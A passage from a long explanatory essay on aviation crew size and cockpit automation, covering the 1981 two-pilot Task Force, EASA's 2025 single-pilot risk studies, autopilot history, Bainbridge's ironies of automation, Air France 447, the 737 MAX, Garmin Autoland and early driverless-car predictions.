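Most of the gap in the first row came from the Boeing 747, an aircraft with a three-person crew, on which turbulence had injured people. A smaller crew would not have prevented those injuries, so the row is weaker evidence for two-person crews than it seems, even though it shows the only difference that passed the Task Force's test of statistical significance.

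The last row favours three-person crews, probably because their flights were longer. The figures imply an average flight of about 55 minutes for two-person crews and 1 hour 50 minutes for three-person crews. Most accidents happen near an airport, so a crew that makes many short flights will have a worse hourly rate even if it is just as good at each take-off and landing. The Task Force therefore preferred rates per departure. Two-person crews had 1.46 crew-related accidents per million departures and three-person crews had 1.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

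Small decisions about which accidents to count could also change which crew size looked safer. An earlier FAA study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the Task Force applied the FAA's own criteria more consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents, and the two-person rate became slightly higher.

Other records were mixed. In voluntary reports, three-person crews reported more near-collisions per departure, while two-person crews more often reported straying from their assigned altitude. In near-collisions where a three-person crew noticed the other aircraft in time to react, the third person saw it first 37% of the time. That is slightly more than an equal share, despite the poor view from the third seat, and it is some of the better evidence for the unions. However, it does not show how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft in time anyway. The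 worst collision of the period, over San Diego in 1978, involved a Boeing 727 with a three-person crew.

### How little one clean year proves

In 1980, US airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. Two-person crews flew about 42% of them, or roughly 1.7 million, which seems like strong evidence that two people are enough.

If something has not happened in *n* attempts, statisticians use the *rule of three* to conclude with about 95% confidence that its true rate is below 3/*n*. This is because, if each flight has a small chance *p* of a fatal accident, the chance of *n* flights without one is about e^(−*np*), which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. For two-person crews in 1980, 3 divided by 1.68 million gives an upper limit of about 1.8 fatal accidents per million flights.

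That limit is too high to be reassuring, because the fatal accident rate for US passenger jets had been below one per million flights for years. Even if two-person crews had averaged one fatal accident per million flights, they would have had about a 19% chance of a year without one. Three-person crews flew the other 58% of flights and had no fatal accidents either. To lower the limit to 0.1 per million, two-person crews would have needed 30 million flights without a fatal accident, which would have taken about 18 years at their 1980 pace.

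### The verdict

McLucas and his colleagues had more than 14 years of evidence from jets with two-person crews, which had made over 19 million departures. On 2 July 1981 they reported unanimously that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to be true of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, provided these passed certification.

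They called the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim is slightly stronger than the first. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews in ten years, so few that a modest benefit from a third person might not show up.

Their other evidence against the third person was also mixed. The third person had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of 12 approach and landing accidents with three-person crews. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which a warning prevented an accident. They had better grounds for saying that many of the unions' worries had other remedies. For example, they recommended collision-avoidance equipment, fewer interruptions from the cabin, and training to recognise when a colleague is quietly becoming ill.

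ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the decision. The Task Force had been asked only about safety, so unlike most of the people who had ruled on locomotive firemen, it proposed no plan for phasing out the job.

### What later decades showed

Two-person cockpits were already spreading fast. In 1965 ten airlines had 39 two-crew jets between them, and by the end of 1983, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), 227 airlines had 2,457. Around 1990 even the largest new long-range airliners, such as the Boeing 747-400, had no seat for a flight engineer. Engineers kept working on older aircraft until airlines retired the planes, in some cases as late as the 2000s.

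Flying became much safer over the same period. The fall in fatality rates that Waymo cites came long after manufacturers had stopped designing airliners for three-person cockpit crews. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airliner accident killed more than one person on board.

This record shows that two-person crews are not seriously dangerous, though ALPA had mostly not claimed they were. It doesn't show whether a third person would have made flying even safer, because engines, weather information, training, and warnings of terrain and other aircraft all improved at the same time, and hardly any modern airliners fly with three-person crews for comparison.

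A few emergencies suggest that extra people can help. In 1989 a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. Its three crew members and an off-duty instructor steered it to a runway mainly by varying engine power, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. When an engine burst on a Qantas A380 in 2010, five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they spent most of an hour working through the fault messages before landing safely. Such cases are rare, and paying a third person on every flight would be an expensive way to prepare for them.

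### The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

Current proposals for smaller crews come in two forms. In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and both are in the cockpit for take-off and landing. In *single-pilot operations*, there is only one pilot for the whole flight.

The first idea appeals to long-haul airlines because many of their flights now carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Airbus worked with Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to fly the A350 with only one pilot at the controls for much of the cruise, starting around 2025.

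ALPA once wanted three people in the cockpit and now defends a crew of two. Writing in the union's magazine, Freeze (2022) calls two experienced, trained and rested pilots an airliner's most important safety feature. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* credits pilots with much of the industry's safety record, and names Airbus, Honeywell, Dassault and Xwing as companies whose automation could reduce crews. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, argues in *Flight Crew Complement* that another crew member should check every action that affects safety. ALPA's *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck* adds a legal argument that US design standards for airliners already assume two pilots, so an airline could not simply leave a seat empty.

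Cutting the cockpit crew from two to one differs from the last reduction because, as with train crews, it leaves nobody else to catch a mistake or take over the controls. ALPA resisted the last reduction too, and the two-person cockpit turned out well, but that doesn't mean a one-person cockpit would.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American figures from the 1980s on pilots who became incapacitated. On scheduled airline flights there were 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all of them. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The comparison is rough because the figures come from accident data, which may miss a lone pilot who felt faint and then recovered. Even so, it is more direct evidence for keeping a second pilot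 than any the unions had in 1981 for keeping a third crew member.

### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study both proposals. In June 2025, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presented the results on flying alone in the cruise. The researchers wanted to know whether the new arrangement could offer an equivalent level of safety, meaning that it would be at least as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

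Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance on "controlled rest", one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new proposal was for one pilot to fly alone for about 150 minutes at a time while the other was away from the controls, perhaps asleep in a separate rest area.

The researchers interviewed companies, reviewed earlier studies, surveyed thousands of European pilots and ran two sets of simulator tests. One set used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness and boredom. The other used an A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot coped with normal flying, equipment failures and a passenger's medical emergency.

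Some results were encouraging for the manufacturers. In the A320 tests, lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as they did otherwise. But few pilots took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

Other results were less encouraging. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also said they were bored, as Fitts and his colleagues would have expected of people with little to do but monitor a machine. In the A350 tests, one pilot who faced the medical emergency alone chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

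Rutten and colleagues identified three main gaps.

- **Incapacitation.** In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of about 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could match a human colleague at this. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that would be slower, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.
- **Cross-checking.** A machine can check some predictable actions, but no existing system can check every decision. People who check their own work tend to miss their own mistakes.
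- **Waking up.** Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. In the tests, pilots found it hard to stay out of decisions for a fixed recovery period, especially if the pilot who had been resting was the captain.

Having one pilot fly while the other slept also posed practical difficulties. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for the whole shift, although healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have perhaps 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

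The researchers concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying the idea is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to watch the pilot and reduce the workload, so they could not judge how well those systems would work. The conclusions are the researchers' own and do not commit EASA.

The researchers also expected little economic benefit unless regulators allowed pilots to work longer duty periods as well, and they found no sign of plans to do that.

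### One pilot for the whole flight

Flying with one pilot is already normal in small aircraft, including some business jets. The largest aircraft that European regulators certify for one pilot can carry 19 passengers. Regulators accept a lower standard for these aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people, so Rutten and colleagues ruled out simply applying the small-aircraft rules to large airliners.

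They considered several substitutes for the second pilot. A flight attendant with some pilot training could take over in an emergency, but would need constant practice, and every flight would have to carry one. A pilot on the ground could help through a radio link, which would have to be reliable and secure against attack. If each flight had its own ground pilot, the airline would save nothing. If one ground pilot looked after several flights, the pilot would face long periods of boredom and then a sudden emergency.

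The remaining option is automation that can take over from the pilot. Near the ground, a pilot's collapse could cause a crash within seconds, so the aircraft would have to detect it almost at once, safely abandon or complete a take-off, and choose an airport and land there by itself. An airliner would therefore have to be able to fly almost autonomously before it was safe with one pilot. That pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft, get less and less practice at flying by hand, and be there mainly to make decisions when something unforeseen happened. If that is right, going from one pilot to none may be a smaller technical step than going from two to one.

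### Who has to prove what

The evidence about crew size was inconclusive in both 1981 and 2025, but the outcomes were opposite. One reason is that two-person jets had been flying for more than 14 years when the Task Force met, so it could check whether anything in their record justified adding a third person. No airline has a similar record of flying large passenger jets with one pilot, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to remove the second. American railroads that want one-person crews face the same burden.

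A company cannot easily meet this burden with statistics. Airlines worldwide now have roughly one fatal accident for every several million flights. By the rule of three, it would take 15 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show that the rate was no more than one per five million, and regulators would have to permit those flights before they had the proof. The evidence will therefore have to come from tests of particular functions, such as how quickly a system detects that a pilot has collapsed. This makes the test of equivalence hard to pass, but manufacturers could improve their chances by letting independent researchers examine their systems.

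### Where the proposals stand

Cathay Pacific's target date passed without any such flights. European and American rules still require two pilots on commercial flights by large jets. EASA appears to have postponed rules for lone pilots during cruise, and to be looking first at how new cockpit equipment could make two-pilot flights safer.

Manufacturers have continued to develop cockpit automation. In 2023 Airbus announced that it was using an A350 to test a system that could choose a diversion airport and land there if the crew could not. It has also worked on automatic taxiing and take-off, so far for cockpits with two pilots. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system that lands them without a pilot's help, which passengers can switch on with a button. In December 2025 one of these systems, made by Garmin, landed a twin-engine turboprop in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure.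 The two pilots on board were conscious and let it finish the landing.

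## What autopilots did to the pilot's job

The two pilots who remain in an airliner's cockpit do much less of the flying than their predecessors did. Automated systems first kept aircraft level, then landed them, then followed the whole route, and finally blocked some of the pilot's commands. Pilots stayed in the cockpit at every stage, so their objections were less about jobs than about trust, skill and who should have final control.

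### Keeping the wings level

Early aircraft tipped with every gust, so the pilot constantly had to level them. Lawrence Sperry, a young American inventor, automated these corrections with gyroscopes. A spinning gyroscope resists tilting, so it gives a fixed reference as the aircraft moves around it. Sperry's 40-pound stabiliser used four gyroscopes turning 7,000 times a minute, according to HistoryNet. When the aircraft rolled or pitched, its movement relative to the gyroscopes opened valves, and compressed air drove pistons that moved the control surfaces until the aircraft was level again.

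Sperry demonstrated his autopilot at a safety competition near Paris in June 1914. He flew past the judges with his hands in the air, and on the last pass he stood on one wing and his mechanic on the other, leaving the pilot's seat empty. A few days later, a New York Times editorial insisted that aeroplanes would never be even as stable as airships. By 1916 the newspaper was announcing that a new autopilot made aircraft "foolproof", according to Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016).

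The Navy pilot who supervised the earlier tests, Patrick Bellinger, had distrusted the stabiliser and tended to grab the controls when it seemed slow. On one flight he made himself wait, waited too long, and the aircraft flew into the water off San Diego. Surprisingly, the crash won him over to the device. Pilots who supervise far better machines still have to choose, as he did, between stepping in early, without learning whether the machine would have coped, and waiting, at the risk of a crash.

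Airliners had autopilots by 1933. They seem to have met little organised resistance, probably because they took over tiring work and left the pilot in command.

### Landing in fog

Automatic landing met more hesitation. Britain led its development because fog could close Heathrow for days. An approaching aircraft followed two radio beams, one for direction and one for the angle of descent, but the beams were too inaccurate to use below about 200 feet. Government engineers laid magnetic cables beside the runway to guide the aircraft along its centre, and built a radio altimeter accurate to within two feet. In the last seconds the system raised the nose, closed the throttles and, if there was a crosswind, lined the aircraft up with the runway. Better radio beams later made the cables unnecessary.

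By October 1958 the engineers had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. In *Blind Landing* (1959), their superintendent, Charnley, argued that the machine landed more precisely than a human pilot and could land in worse weather. Airlines still held back. In *Fog Landings for Airliners* (1963), Stewart, a former test pilot, called their nervousness understandable, since an aeroplane can't slow down in fog as a ship or a car can. But he thought this was also why landing in fog asked too much of a human. He explained that the equipment could be made trustworthy by using three copies of a system, so that two could outvote a faulty one. With only two copies, a disagreement wouldn't show which was wrong.

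American officials preferred to give the pilot better instruments and keep a human "in the loop". They changed their minds after trying the British automatic landing system on one of their own aircraft in 1961. A British Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965, and by 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings.

Pilots still make most landings by hand, even though the capability objection proved completely wrong. Automatic landing needs suitable equipment on the ground, and other aircraft have to stay well clear of the radio beams. That separation roughly halved the number of landings at Heathrow during a long fog in 2006. Automatic landing also has wind limits, such as a 25-knot crosswind for the Boeing 747-400. The American preference made a partial comeback in 1989, when Alaska Airlines pilots began landing by hand in dense fog, using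 a display that projects guidance onto a glass screen in front of them.

### From flying to managing

*Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes the later automation as a series of loops, each slower than the one inside it. The basic autopilot corrects speed or heading within about half a second. Guidance systems of the early 1980s coordinated several such settings over about 15 seconds. Flight management computers, added in the mid-1980s, work over about a minute. Pilots enter the route, the aircraft's weight and the forecast winds. The computer then calculates the climb, cruise and descent and sends targets to the autopilot and the engines.

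Pilots commonly complained that they could no longer tell what the aircraft was about to do. Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, found that the automation still surprised about half of them. In 1992 an Air Inter A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people, probably because the crew had entered a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which the same entry meant 3,300 feet a minute.

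The A320, which entered service in 1988, also brought *fly-by-wire* limits to airliners. Its control stick sends electrical signals to computers, which determine how far to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, or raising the nose so far that the wings stall and lose much of their lift. Slate quotes an aviation expert who said in 1986 that the system would protect everyone on board from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

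Pilots who objected asked what would happen if the dangerous command was the right one. Both sides could cite China Airlines Flight 006. In 1985 the Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific, the crew relied on the autopilot for too long, and the plane fell about 30,000 feet. Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, use it as an example of pilots who lost track of what the automation was doing. The crew recovered by pulling about twice the g-force that an A320 would allow, but the A320's limits might have prevented the dive.

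Boeing answered the objection with the 777, which entered service in 1995 and resists a dangerous command but gives way if the pilot pushes or pulls hard enough. Neither approach has clearly proved better. Airbus reports that jets with fly-by-wire limits lose control in flight much less often than the previous generation did, but Airbus sells such jets, and newer aircraft differ in many other ways. The limits can also go wrong. In 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings to the computers, which twice pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening, and more than 100 people were hurt.

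Boy thinks the pilot's job changed from controlling the aircraft to managing the systems that control it. This describes the new job well, but Boy's claim that "everything went right" once people understood the change is too generous, given the crashes described below.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of what is wrong with that job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, mainly studied the control rooms of industrial plants but took some examples from cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

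1. Designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can.
2. The operator is left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine and taking over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires practised hands, a good knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its current state. People lose all of these when a machine does the work.
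4. The machine usually hands over when something is already wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.
5. So automation can make the hardest part of the operator's job harder by taking away the easy parts.

Bainbridge's third step covers several things operators lose when they stop controlling a plant by hand. Manual skill fades without use. Knowledge becomes harder to recall when it isn't used, and classroom teaching doesn't replace it. Operators also need time to build a picture of the plant's current state, which is why those who controlled a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. She also reported a worry that the first automated systems were "riding on" the skills of people who had once done the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

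Watching the machine is no easier, because even motivated people cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm has to do it instead, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because they cannot check its decisions in time and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

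Pilots can get very little practice at handling automation failures. Suppose the automation fails once in every 100,000 flight hours and a pilot flies 800 hours a year. The pilot will meet a failure once in 125 years on average, and about four in five pilots will never meet one in a 30-year career. But an airline with 5,000 such pilots, flying in pairs, will have about 20 failures a year. It has to prepare all 5,000 for an event that will happen to about 40 of them each year. Bainbridge wrote that perhaps the final irony is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

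The ironies do not imply that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. The risk depends on how often the machine fails multiplied by how often the pilots then fail to cope. Suppose an older system failed once in 10,000 hours and pilots mishandled 5% of the failures, which gives one crash in 200,000 hours. If the new system fails once in 100,000 hours and out-of-practice pilots mishandle 20%, there is one crash in 500,000 hours. The pilots have become four times worse at the emergency, and crashes have still fallen by 60%. (These figures are invented, but any real case has the same structure.)

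Bainbridge wanted to keep the automation, but she suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise in simulators. She also suggested that machines should fail obviously, because a control system that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. If a failure would develop within seconds, she thought the response had to be automatic, and that nobody should build the plant if an automatic response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She predicted that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because some tasks were not worth the cost of automating and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human in them.

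### Which skills fade

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' manual skills had declined less than Bainbridge's argument suggests. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, including those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved in flying by hand, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

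The study covered only sixteen pilots, all of whom had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, so its results may not apply to the next generation. They do suggest that an airline could miss a loss of mental skills if it only asked pilots to fly a few approaches by hand. Pilots who paid closer attention while the automation was flying seemed to keep more of those skills.

Paying attention is hard, though, because people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which is called *automation complacency*. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored for engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults the system missed. They caught about four-fifths when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about a third when it stayed constant. They caught nearly all of them when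 they had nothing to do except monitor, so the trouble in these fairly short sessions came from having other work to do, as pilots usually do. Sellen and Horvitz also describe *automation bias*, a related habit of accepting whatever the system recommends or doing nothing until it gives an alert.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot switched off, as designed, because the speed readings disagreed. The loss of reliable speed data also removed the limits that normally stop the pilot from stalling the aircraft. The captain was resting, and the two copilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with alarms sounding.

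The speed readings recovered within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never showed that they understood it. The warning then misled them further by stopping when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and starting again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off, killing all 228 people on board. The official French report, as quoted by Slate, found that the pilots had lost "cognitive control of the situation".

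This closely matches Bainbridge's argument, because the pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and no time to work out what was happening. But the same fault had occurred on about a dozen other Airbus flights that investigators reviewed, and those crews had kept control, so most pilots could evidently manage the handover. American regulators responded to this and other accidents by urging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often and by requiring simulator training in full stalls, which is roughly what Bainbridge had recommended in 1983.

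### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 737 MAX crashes, the pilots had to counteract the plane's own software. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual.

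In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly soon after take-off from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The evening before, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

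Boeing then reminded pilots of that procedure, and the MAX kept flying. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. American accident investigators found that Boeing's tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

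The pilots were formally on the loop, but nobody had told the Lion Air crew that MCAS existed. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares readings from two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot push the nose down with more force than the pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column.

### What the machines prevented

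Despite these crashes, flying became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation explains only part of this improvement, but flight management computers and fly-by-wire mostly spread during this period, so any harm they did by weakening pilots' skills was small compared with the total gain in safety.

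Since 2014 the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a student who had passed out in a tight turn and whose jet was diving at supersonic speed. By the early 2020s the developers credited the system with saving at least a dozen pilots. These cases are more convincing than most safety statistics because the flight recordings show where each aircraft was heading.

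Fighter pilots had worried that such a system would take over the controls while they were deliberately flying low. In response, the engineers made doing no harm their first priority, staying out of the pilot's way their second, and avoiding the ground their third. The system waits until a capable pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. MCAS had almost the opposite design, since it could act repeatedly on one bad reading when the aircraft was in no danger.

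Pilots have also crashed after obeying a person instead of a machine. Airliners carry equipment that detects a possible collision and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, it told a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo jet whose crew was descending as its own equipment had instructed, and 71 people died. Aviation authorities then clarified that pilots should follow the equipment. Boy describes this equipment as shifting authority from the ground to the aircraft and from humans to machines.

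### The first emergency automatic landing

Garmin's emergency landing system, which regulators first certified in 2020, shifts more authority from the pilot to the machine. The Air Current, an aviation news site, traces the system to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing. Once active, the system chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio announcements, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It can start automatically or at the press of a button.

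Garmin Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in Colorado. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The system switched itself on, flew them to an airport near Denver, and sent controllers an automated message that the pilots were incapacitated, which they were not. Early reports also made the landing sound like a rescue of unconscious pilots. According to the operator's statement to AIN, the pilots left the system on because they were in cloud and ice above mountains, did not know why the pressure had failed, and could use either all of the system or none of it.

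Garmin and the US regulator had not planned for this. They assumed that the alternative was an aircraft with no working pilot, so the system could meet a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing equipment. The flight manual limits its use to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The system cannot abandon a landing and try again, and the pilots could not change radio frequency without switching it off. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event.

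The landing shows that the system can work in bad conditions. The two pilots were conscious and would probably have landed safely without it, so it doesn't count as a life saved in the way the F-16 cases do. Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and this was still its only recorded use in an emergency.

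### Who takes the blame

According to The Air Current, if the King Air had crashed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for leaving the system on, whether or not they had the information to supervise it properly. Madeleine Elish, the anthropologist who wrote the Slate article, calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human in an automated system takes the blame, even with only partial control, and so protects the technology's reputation.

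Elish based the idea partly on *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilot lawsuits that she and Tim Hwang published in 2015. They found that courts kept treating the pilot as responsible while machines took over more of the control. In an early example from 1949, a federal judge in Ohio ruled on a collision involving an army aircraft flying on autopilot, and held that the people in charge of the aircraft still had to keep a lookout. That seems fair for a simple autopilot that could not detect other aircraft, but it becomes less fair as autopilots do more of the flying and pilots can see less of how they work.

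Air France 447 is Elish's clearest example. News reports concentrated on the pilots' errors and gave less coverage to the known, unfixed fault in the speed sensors or to how automation had left the crew short of practice. But the pilots did make serious mistakes, and other crews coped with the same fault, which is a reason not to excuse the Air France pilots entirely. Elish's point is stronger as a claim about how people divide the blame than as a defense of the pilots as blameless.

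The 737 MAX shows that the blame does not always stay with the human. After the second crash, Boeing's chief executive suggested that the pilots had not completely followed procedure. But investigators, regulators and prosecutors focused on the company, which agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Who gets blamed matters for safety as well as fairness. In the five months between the crashes, Boeing treated the problem as one that pilots should know how to handle and left the faulty design in service.

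Companies that want to remove the pilot from the aircraft are planning for the question of who will be accountable for a flight, which also arises with safety drivers in self-driving cars. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, told The Air Current that it expects a trained pilot on the ground to be responsible for each flight, because aviation already works that way. The aviation consultant Anna Dietrich told the site that only a human or an organisation made up of humans can be accountable. If an organisation can be accountable, the need for accountability is a reason to name who answers for a flight, but it does not by itself require a pilot in the cockpit.

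## Predictions about driverless cars and what happened

Pilots stayed in the cockpit as automation took over most of the flying. Car companies expected cars to stop needing drivers within a few years, while sceptics, some of whom cited aviation, expected a person to stay involved. Both groups made predictions specific enough to check.

The idea of a driverless car is much older than the technology. *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015) describes an empty car that lurched down Broadway in August 1925 while a man in the car behind steered it by radio. At the 1939 World's Fair in New York, General Motors showed visitors a model of a future America, set in 1960, with largely automated cars on its expressways. Progress was slow. When the American military research agency DARPA held a 150-mile desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, the best entry got stuck after 7 miles, according to the Rockefeller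 Foundation.

### The left turn

That same year, Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, tried to work out which jobs computers would leave to people. The two economists reasoned that because computers follow rules, they can take over a task only if somebody can express it in rules. Driving in traffic was one of their examples of a task that nobody could express that way. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote their remark that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows when turning left across traffic. The driver has to pick out cars, traffic lights, billboards, trees and perhaps a policeman, and judge which might be hazards.

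A longer quotation in Memex's *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* shows that they were more careful than their reputation suggests. They called the programming problem enormously difficult "at present", except in highly structured situations. They also expected the division of work between humans and computers to keep changing.

In October 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, and many people took this as a refutation of Levy and Murnane's skepticism about driverless cars. Levy and Murnane replied in *Dancing with Robots* (2013) that the car relied on hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and had a human driver for emergencies. It also lacked common sense. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street brakes because a child may follow, while a computer might detect only a small, harmless object.

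This was a fair reply in 2013, but it is much weaker now. Google's project became Waymo, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Up to June 2026, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down everything a driver knows. Engineers largely avoided the problem by training software on huge numbers of examples, from which it learned patterns without anyone having to state them.

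### The argument from submarines, spacecraft and airliners

David Mindell, an MIT historian and engineer who is also a pilot, had a different reason for doubt. He accepted that machines could do a great deal, but argued in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* that combinations of people and machines had repeatedly worked better than full automation. MIT News' *Robots and us* sets out his main examples. Engineers once expected deep-sea vehicles to work alone, but better communications made it more useful to keep people in contact with them. Planners expected the Apollo astronauts to be little more than passengers, but the astronauts used the computer to control the moon landings. Airliners can land themselves in some conditions, yet their pilots constantly make small corrections and catch other people's mistakes.

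Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that the book had 30 to 40 such examples, and that human judgment had tempered the automation in every one. He recommended a "perfect five", the middle of Sheridan's ten-level scale. He expected fully driverless cars to find a place in settings such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, but not to be the most successful kind of automated car. He also expected people to dislike handing control to "a big, opaque corporation". He asked who had ever demonstrated a fully autonomous car that was safer than a person, which nobody had done as of 2015.

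The World Economic Forum's *Can cars ever really be driverless?* (2015) also argued that giving a process to a computer rarely ends the need for people. Ashley Nunes, a transport researcher at MIT, told Undark (2018) that he and his colleagues could not find one safety-critical system without real-time human oversight. In April 2018, he and two colleagues wrote in Nature that "some form of human intervention will always be required". Jackson (2018) quoted this passage in *Nature article on driverless cars*, a message to a system safety mailing list.

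Nunes argued in a Nature comment of 8 May 2019 that automation seldom removes the human entirely. New Savanna's *Who benefits from driverless cars (not the poor)* (2019) quotes another part of the comment, where he complained that researchers were repeating the industry's talking points instead of asking who would gain. The two points are connected because fares that cover the wages of the people who supervise the cars may be too high for poorer passengers.

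All of these arguments depend on cars developing as aircraft and submarines did. But airline pilots are trained professionals who sit beside a colleague and, at cruising height, usually have some time to think, while a driver may be distracted by a phone, with no colleague to help and only a second or two to react. So a way of dividing the work between person and machine that works in a cockpit might work badly in a car.

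### What the companies promised

At first, the optimists' predictions were less accurate than the sceptics'. Ford and Nissan expected drivers to take their hands off the wheel in 2020, according to ITPro's *Have driverless cars stalled?*, and there were bolder promises than theirs.

| Company and year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
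| Nissan, 2013 | Self-driving cars on sale by 2020 | Its cars on sale in 2020 still needed a driver's supervision |
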